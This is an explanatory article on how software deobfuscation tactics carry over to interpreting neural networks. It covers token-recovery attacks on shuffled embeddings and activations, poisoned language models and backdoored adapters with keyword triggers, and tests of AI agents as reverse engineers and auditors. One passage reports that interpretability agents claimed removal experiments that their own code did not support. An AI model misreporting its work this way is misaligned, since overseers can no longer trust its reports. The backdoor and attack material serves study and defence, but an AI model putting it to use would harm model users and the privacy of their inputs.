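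The differences the study observed must come mostly from something other than the shuffle. The obvious candidates are the two models' different training texts, training schedules and random starting weights. The study had no third model, trained like the shuffled one but with ordinary numbering, to separate these effects from the shuffle's. It also tested only eight sentences.

Its account of single attention heads is also inconsistent. It reports in one place that heads 9.6 and 9.9 (the layer and the head) matter most in both models, and in another that they lose their clear role in the shuffled one. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 9.6 would normally play different roles in two separately trained networks, and a match would be a coincidence.

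The modest result that remains is that patching found a similar route for one task in two separately trained models. It also doesn't describe what an outsider could do, because a researcher needs the secret numbering to know which rows belong to "Mary" and "John" and compare their scores.

### Matching instead of guessing

An outsider can often recover the numbering when there is a public copy to compare with. *An Inversion Attack Against Obfuscated Embedding Matrix in Language Model Inference* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a scheme that shuffles the rows of a public model's embedding table and, in effect, adds the same amount to every entry in a row. The row (0.3, 0.8, 0.1) might become (0, 0.5, −0.2), but the differences between consecutive entries are still 0.5 and −0.7. The attack computes these differences for every row and looks for the closest match in the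 public table. It identified all the tokens, even after further training had altered the rows.

Shuffled activations give way to a similar attack. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, assume that the attacker has the model's weights and sees the activations from one layer for a secret prompt:

1. Run the model on every possible first token and keep the one whose activation matches the secret one.
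2. Add every possible second token to it and compare again.
3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

An attacker could try every possible prompt, but the number of prompts grows exponentially with their length. *PermLLM* considered this attack but described it as needing exponential computing power. Each activation in such a model depends only on the tokens up to that point, so an attacker can instead test one token at a time, and the work then grows only in proportion to the prompt's length.

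If the scheme has shuffled the entries of every activation, the attacker sorts both lists before comparing them. For example, (0.2, −1.3, 0.7) and its shuffled version (0.7, 0.2, −1.3) both become (−1.3, 0.2, 0.7). If it has shuffled the order of the positions too, the attacker compares each candidate with all the activations that are still unmatched. The attack doesn't search through the permutations, so their huge number doesn't matter. With both kinds of shuffling, it recovered 97.6 to 99.9 per cent of 1,000 prompts without error, depending on the model and layer. The prompts had up to 50 tokens, and the version of the attack for unshuffled activations typically took about two minutes on a 50-token prompt.

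Other defences add noise or mix the embeddings of similar tokens. *DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026) trained an attack model to undo such changes, partly on the scrambled data. Against ObfusLM, which combines shuffling with mixing, it recovered 73.5 per cent of tokens, compared with 26.2 per cent for the best earlier attack. On detailed tasks, such as generating text, the defences that kept the protected model useful also left enough structure for the attack to work. Some noise-based defences did protect the text in simpler tasks, such as classifying whole sentences.

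Kim and Kang (2026), in *AlienLM*, report the opposite result for a different kind of relabelling. They replace each token with another that has a similar meaning but looks different, so that "Hello World" becomes "Dear crazy" followed by some punctuation, and then train an existing model further on the encoded text. The model kept 82 to 87 per cent of its normal score on standard tests. The attacks they tried recovered fewer than 0.22 per cent of the tokens, even with access to the adapted weights.

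The matching attacks probably fail here because there are no shuffled rows to match. The server reads "Dear" as the ordinary token "Dear", and the token-by-token attack would return only the coded text, which the server already has. The secret is safer in what the model has learned than in the order of a table, though Kim and Kang do not claim a formal guarantee and a better attack may exist.

### What cryptographers can and cannot hide

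None of these schemes, nor any commercial protector, comes with a proof that analysts can't undo it. Cryptographers have studied what such a proof could guarantee. The strongest guarantee would be that anything an analyst can efficiently learn from the obfuscated code, they could also learn by running the program and looking only at its outputs. Barak and others showed in 2001 that no obfuscator can provide this for every program.

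Their proof uses two programs that contain the same secret random numbers, α and β:

- C returns β if its input is α, and 0 for any other input.
- D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

Let Z be a program that always returns 0. Someone who can only run C would have to guess α to see anything but 0, so in practice they can't tell C from Z, even if they can also run D. But someone with the code can give it to D, which returns 1 for C's code and 0 for Z's. Obfuscating C doesn't prevent this, because the obfuscated version must still return β for α. Barak and others then combined C and D into a single program that an analyst can run on its own code.

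The theorem rules out a universal obfuscator, but it does not mean that analysts can break every obfuscated program. For example, a program that only checks a password can hide the password well by storing a cryptographic hash of it.

A weaker kind of protection, indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible in principle. If two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, no efficient analyst can tell which one an obfuscated version came from. For example, this applies to x + y and (x XOR y) + 2(x AND y) once the shorter one is padded to the same size. C and Z don't contradict this, because they give different outputs for α and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

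In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build such an obfuscator, provided that four mathematical problems cryptographers had already studied are as hard as they appear. The construction is far too slow for ordinary software. It also isn't guaranteed to hide any particular fact about a program. If every program with the same size and behaviour reveals a fact, the obfuscated version may reveal it too.

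A neural network is also a program, and in principle someone could deliberately build one that defeats every efficient inspection.

### What accidental superposition has in common with each case

The compressed Tracr networks come closest to ordinary superposition, because both result from training with too few dimensions. But an ordinary network was never trained to match a compiled original. If training re-encoded a variable in a Tracr network despite a penalty for doing so, an analyst of an ordinary network should expect to recover one of several workable descriptions.

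Shuffled and superposed networks both give an analyst unlabeled vectors. Shuffling loses no information, so finding the original order recovers the whole network, and the matching attacks find that order by comparing the network with a public model. Reordering the dimensions of a superposed network does not separate its overlapping features, and no public model exists in which the same features are already separate.

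Superposition resembles cryptographic obfuscation only in that many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. The cryptographic guarantee rests on random choices the obfuscator makes for that purpose, and on a proof that breaking the obfuscation would require solving a hard problem. No such proof covers the weights that training produces. A particular network may be very hard to read, but the theory doesn't imply that it must be.

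## Which deobfuscation tactics carry over to neural networks

Software reverse engineers have reason to expect that they can understand any protected program. The computer can run the code, so the code "must eventually be decrypted". Itay Yona, an expert in the field, gave this argument to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda in a call, and Nanda recorded it in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*.

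The argument works well for a packed program, whose file contains only encrypted code. A processor can't execute encrypted instructions, so the program has to decrypt them into memory, where an analyst can copy them. AI agents copied the code of two packed programs this way in a test that Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues describe in *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*.

A network doesn't have to decode its features in this way. In the earlier example, "plural" along (0.6, 0.8) and "French" along (1, 0) together gave the activation (5, 4). A neuron in the next layer could respond to both with the weights (1.6, 0.8), the sum of the two directions, and output 1.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 11.2. This uses both features without computing their separate strengths, 5 for "plural" and 2 for "French". Later layers can keep using such mixtures all the way to the output.

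A weaker form of the argument still holds. The weights contain everything the network needs, and its inputs and outputs are ordinary words, so researchers could turn small transformers into programs by multiplying weight matrices together until the rows and columns stood for letters. There may be no decoded version to find between the input and the output. Yona pointed to the same difference, noting that software usually represents its inputs in standard ways, while a network's representations are hard to find.

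Yona also warned against trying to decompile everything. Experts guess what a program does, find the part that matters and examine only that part closely. The table shows how well seven such tactics work on neural networks.

| Tactic | Network counterpart | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a run | Recording activations | Yes, with the same coverage gap |
| Slicing back from the output | Pruning the network to a circuit | Yes, but the cut-off is a matter of degree |
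| Exact simplification | Replacing neurons with sparse features | Only for networks built like programs |
| Deleting dead branches | Removing directions that have no effect | Not safely |
| Labelling code by context | Describing when a component matters | Partly, and best in sparse networks |
| Recognising a tool's fingerprints | Looking for recurring motifs | Yes, as a source of guesses |
| Synthesis from inputs and outputs | Finding a short program with the same behaviour | Only for small functions |

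### Traces and the inputs they miss

A network is easier to trace than a protected program because it doesn't check for debuggers and a researcher can save every activation. But a trace still covers only the inputs someone tried, just as the trace of the hash program missed the branch that prints "Correct!".

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how much this matters for explanations of single weights. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions to pick out such places, with conditions such as "the token is a number from 200 to 202".

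To test a description of a weight's function, they restored the weight only where the description applied, and then only where it didn't. Suppose the model's loss is 2.00 normally and 2.10 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.02, those places account for 80 per cent of the weight's effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.09, the other places account for 10 per cent. A description passes if the first figure is at least 75 per cent and the second is at most 25 per cent. It must also apply to no more than half of the text, since otherwise "everywhere" would pass.

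In Pythia-70m, a small language model trained in the ordinary way, 12 per cent of the sampled weights passed the test on the text used to write their descriptions. On new text from the same source, 5 per cent passed, and only 0.4 per cent passed reliably across ten more samples. Most of the apparent explanations therefore fit the original sample of text but didn't describe the weight itself.

The gap is most serious when someone has hidden a behaviour on purpose. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appears. A trace without the keyword looks normal. Pushan avoids this problem in virtualized programs by reading both destinations of a jump from the bytecode, but a network has no jumps. The nearest equivalent is to examine the weights without running the model.

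Goworek and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, the weights of a clean and a poisoned model as plain text, and did not let it run code. It picked the poisoned model in all ten runs when the poison had been present throughout training. When the poison came only at the end, it was right in seven runs out of ten, a score that guessing would match or beat about one time in six. It never found the keyword that triggers the poisoned behavior. Its main clue was that some rare tokens had trained vectors only in the poisoned model, probably because the gibberish in the poison used the whole vocabulary.

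### Slicing back from an answer

In an ordinary network almost every weight is nonzero, so a strict slice back from the output would contain nearly the whole network. Researchers instead keep only the parts that contribute enough to the output.

*MechRL* (2026) describes the usual procedure for finding the circuit behind a model's behaviour. Researchers choose a behaviour, collect texts that produce it and decide how to measure it. They treat the model as a graph of attention heads and neuron layers, and remove parts one after another as long as the measured behaviour holds. The remaining parts are the circuit. The search can involve tens of thousands of connections, and several algorithms now automate it.

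The size of a circuit depends on how much lost performance the researcher accepts, whereas an instruction in a program either contributes to a value or doesn't. Splitting the network into finer parts also makes circuits bigger. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that earlier circuits built from dictionary features needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour.

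Slicing has a similar limitation in both fields. Coogan and colleagues' slices left out how the program calculated memory addresses, and attribution graphs leave out how attention determines where each token gets its information. These omissions keep the result small, but they lose the explanation when the choice of location is what needs explaining. In software, an analyst can recover some of the missing information by looking for jumps that depend on a comparison. Attention has no such instruction to look for, because it determines locations using products of activations.

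Slicing is still one of the more useful tactics for networks. Researchers can use it to answer a limited question, as Yona recommends, and then test the answer by removing everything outside the slice.

### Exact rules and approximate codes

Simplifying a linear mixed Boolean-arithmetic expression never changes what the program does, but replacing a network's neurons with sparse features does change the network's behaviour. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a token accuracy of 59 per cent for the best of the company's transcoders, which are of the kind used for attribution graphs. Better algebra would not close this gap completely because interference is part of what the network computes, as in the pentagon example.

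Exact recovery is possible when the network began as a program. In November 2026 researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of a small game-playing network in a single reply, without tools. Goworek and colleagues repeated this for Breakout, a game in which the player returns a ball with a paddle. Astra's network had 20,486 weights, about 96 per cent of which were zero. Two of its units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

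They then asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra, separately, to translate the network back into Python. The two models could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested.

The translation is exact because the units that decide the move have weights of 200 to 1,000. Their inputs are so large that each unit is always fully on or fully off, so a simple "if" can replace it. Claude Opus 5.5 also wrote a Breakout network, but with weights of about 3 for these decisions. Exact rules for that network hold only for positions that can occur in the game. A trained network of the same shape uses nearly all its weights, and half of them are smaller than 0.08. Nobody has turned such a network into exact rules in this way, and its units respond smoothly, so an "if" could replace fewer of them.

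### Dead code and dormant directions

An analyst can delete the dead branch of an opaque predicate once a solver has proved that no input reaches it. Some directions in a network also seem to do nothing, but researchers can activate them in an experiment.

Suppose an activation contains two numbers, u and v. The number u is 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular nouns, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use v, but it is 0 on all ordinary text. On such text, neither number affects what the model writes.

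A researcher now tests the diagonal direction (0.707, 0.707). The run with a plural noun has the activation (1, 0), which reads 0.707 along this direction. The run with a singular noun has (−1, 0), which reads −0.707. To transfer "singular" into the first run, the researcher lowers its reading by 1.414:

(1, 0) − 1.414 × (0.707, 0.707) = (0, −1).

Now v is −1, so the later layers react and the output changes. The researcher may conclude that the model stores grammatical number along the diagonal, although the model never uses the diagonal. The experiment produced an activation that no ordinary text produces. Swapping activations is therefore more convincing when the resulting activation resembles one that ordinary text produces.

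It is also a mistake to remove a direction because it had no effect in a test. Some parts matter only in combination, as the adversarial test of parameter decomposition showed by removing supposedly unimportant components together. Other parts may respond only to a particular input, such as a backdoor's trigger. Goworek and colleagues studied backdoors in adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Some of the adapters made the model insert malicious links or refuse all help. Given the weights of a harmless adapter and one with a backdoor, Astra picked the right one in 13 of 32 cases with one reasoning setting and in 17 of 32 with a higher one, while guessing would get about 16 right.

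To prove that a direction is dead, a solver would need a formula for everything the earlier layers can produce, and for a language model that formula is as large as the model. Weights that are exactly zero need no such proof because they can never contribute anything.

### One component, several jobs

Pushan uses the virtual program counter to distinguish different uses of the same handler. Network components also do different jobs on different inputs, and a single label can hide this.

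In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an attention head in Pythia-160M that an earlier study had called a "previous-token head". The earlier study examined how the model completes sentences with two names. On 150 varied texts, the head attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases. The label may fit the sentences in the earlier study but not the head's behaviour in general.

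Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's Python functions supply the missing context, because each one states where a weight matters. One weight, for example, mattered mostly near speech words such as "called" and "shouted". The approach works much better when training has forced most of the weights to zero:

| Model | Training | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|---|
| Code model | Weight-sparse | 15% |
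| Story model | Weight-sparse | 9.6% |
| Story model, same architecture | Ordinary | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | Ordinary | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison, since they differ mainly in sparsity, but about nine in ten nonzero weights in the sparse model have no reliable description. The functions also use only the text, and at most a few words around each position. Pushan can read the counter from a register, whereas a network may not store anything that identifies which of its jobs a component is doing. An attribution graph avoids this problem by explaining one prompt at a time, but a researcher has to start again for the next.

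### Fingerprints and recurring motifs

Analysts save time by recognising the output of familiar tools, such as the two formulas behind X-Tunnel's opaque predicates. In Yona's example from ordinary software, code that decompresses images does a lot of floating-point multiplication, which is rare elsewhere. If a program's image-handling code calls a block full of such multiplications, the two clues together make it almost certain that the block decompresses images, though either alone would be weaker evidence.

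Nanda suggests a similar approach for networks. Researchers would train a small model to do one thing, work out the mechanism, reduce it to a recognisable pattern and scan larger models for that pattern. Nanda treats a match only as informal evidence. Some patterns do recur, such as the attention heads in many language models that copy earlier text. Astra found such heads in small models during the MIT experiments by multiplying weight tables, a method researchers had published years before.

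A network that resembles a familiar one may still do something else. Goworek and colleagues trained networks to play new games and asked Astra to identify the games from the weights. In one, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and has to dodge its bullets. In all three runs, Astra correctly described a player moving down past moving hazards to a target on the bottom row, but called the game Frogger. It did not notice that the ship was firing the hazards. In Whac-A-Mole, it located all nine holes but thought the player hits a mole by stepping on it. A person can see the positions of objects in a simple heatmap of the first layer's weights, but it is harder to see how the game works.

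Software protectors also plant false fingerprints. Nishizaka and colleagues' test included a program that checked a password with a method close to the cipher XTEA but contained constants resembling those of other ciphers. Several AI agents identified the wrong cipher and kept working on it. Nobody plants such decoys in ordinary training, so a false match in a network is usually a coincidence. Motifs are therefore somewhat more trustworthy than fingerprints in malware, provided that nobody has tampered with the model.

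### Finding a program from its behaviour

Program synthesis works from samples of inputs and outputs, and running a network can produce as many as the search needs. However, there may be no short program that reproduces the network's behavior.

Goworek and colleagues asked Astra, without showing it any images, to write a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its networks classified 50 per cent of images correctly on average, compared with 82 per cent for matching each image to the most similar average digit and 97 per cent for a trained network of the same shape. No short list of rules covers the ways people write a 7. A synthesiser that looked for a short program behind the trained network would probably fail for the same reason. The Breakout network was easy to decompile because a few rules are enough to play the game well.

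Synthesis can work for small functions. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) studies language models as auditors of clinical prediction networks with 105 to 38,401 weights. Some auditors could see the weights, while others had only a calculator and the network's predictions. The ability to compute mattered more than access to the weights. In earlier tests that the paper describes, an agent could infer much of a hidden function's structure from its outputs, but described the overall behaviour better than the local details.

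Sampling also misses local details in software, and a backdoor triggered by a particular keyword is just as hard to find this way. For networks, sampling is most useful on one component at a time, where the function may be simple and the researcher can choose inputs that exercise it.

### Changing the compiler

Malware analysts have to work with the binary they receive, but the developers of a neural network control its training, so they can try to make the network easier to read. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took this approach by training transformers whose weights are almost all zero.

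They trained the models on Python code, starting with ordinary dense weights. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing how many they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which made it harder to spread a concept over many neurons or to use several neurons for one job.

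Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they replaced as many parts of the model as they could with their average activations while keeping the error below a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

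The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in an early layer responds to any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, so the model closes the string with the matching mark.

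Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets among ten tokens averages 0.2, so the model closes both. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit, and it occurred in both the complete sparse model and ordinary models of similar ability. Nanda's proposal depends on this kind of transfer, in which a mechanism found in a readable model predicts a mistake in ordinary ones.

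Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and use as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to reach the level of the strongest models. They also could not keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, still lists both the computing demand and the size limit as unsolved. Some superposition also remains, since on harder tasks the models still spread concepts over a few nodes that have other functions.

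One way around this problem is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with a "bridge" at each layer that converts activations from one model to the other. In one test, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, so it can misrepresent the ordinary model in the same ways as other sparse autoencoders.

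Developers could also have agents write readable weights directly. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes such a system, in which a second agent checks whether people can understand each change. But Goworek and colleagues' digit experiment suggests that written weights fall short on tasks that have no compact rules, which are the tasks people most need networks for.

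### Automated analysts

Many of these tactics require more patience than insight, which makes them suitable for AI agents. Agents have improved very quickly at reverse engineering. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., August 2026) introduced a benchmark called SRE-Bench. Experts spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs for it, averaging about 17,000 lines of code, so that no model could recognise them from its training data. They compiled these into 262 binaries, about half of which are protected with a set of methods that includes obfuscation, virtualization, encrypted code and checks for debuggers. Each binary comes with six tasks, such as decoding a secret file format or undoing the effects of malware, and a model must complete all six to solve it.

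OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 88.0 per cent in one attempt and 99.2 per cent within four. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9 and 68.7 per cent. These runs had no safety restrictions and no limit on cost. With the safeguards customers get, Astra refused so many requests that only 181 binaries produced a result, and it solved 82 per cent of those.

Protection still hinders weaker models. In that public test, which compared otherwise identical binaries, protection cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average from 4.69 tasks out of six to 2.50, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. Astra's average fell by only 0.10, though each point cost one and a half times as much as on unprotected binaries. Astra's result should worry protectors, since their methods depend on making analysis too expensive.

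Nishizaka and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro on 24 competition puzzles in December 2025. In one, the decompiled code appeared to check the password in a function that never runs, and several agents solved the decoy. Claude Code solved that puzzle only when the researchers took the decompiler away. Agents also stuck with their first guesses for too long and lost track of earlier findings. Astra is much stronger than these models, but Spence and colleagues found that on 69 of the binaries, some of its four attempts succeeded and others failed. An analyst without a grader would have to work out which attempts were right.

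Interpretability agents do worse, even on tiny networks. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 84 networks from InterpBench, whose circuits are known because the networks follow compiled programs. They told the agent which parts formed each circuit, about two per network on average. For each part, the agent inspected the activations, proposed a role and tested the proposal by changing the part's output.

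The best model assigned 79 per cent of the parts to the correct one of five roles, compared with 44 per cent for always choosing the most common role. Another model described 83 per cent of the tasks correctly. Detailed descriptions of the parts scored at most 0.59 out of 1. The agents usually began with sensible ideas but designed incomplete tests or wrote code that failed. Only 52 per cent of GPT-5.4's code ran without an error. On a real circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of ten components, including some that were causally redundant.

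These models are older than Astra, so the scores would probably be higher today. Goworek and colleagues' audits allow a more direct comparison, since Astra attempted both tasks: it solved most of SRE-Bench but never found a hidden keyword in a poisoned model. Even this comparison is not quite fair, because Astra had decompilers and debuggers for the binaries but only a text file of weights for the models. Access to tools may matter a great deal. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding that Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a language model to simulate small transformers from their weights and found that it could do single steps of the calculation but not combine them.

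It's also harder to check an agent's work on a network. A reverse engineer can run a recovered program next to the original, but many explanations of a network can't be run. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that agents claimed to have done removal experiments when this was inconsistent with their own code. Comparing an agent's explanation with a published one is a weak test, because the model may have read the published one. Haklay and colleagues found signs of this when they had Claude Opus 4.1 explain six circuits from the literature. The agent did no better overall when it planned its own experiments than when it interpreted a fixed set of results. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* did find that agents improved on explanations written in one pass, but only for single features, where an agent can test a guess by writing a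 few new sentences.

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no published answer. If an agent gives two components the same description, exchanging them should hardly change the model's output. An agent could run this test thousands of times without supervision. The test can expose descriptions that are too broad, but if two components do the same thing and the agent misdescribes both in the same way, they would still pass.
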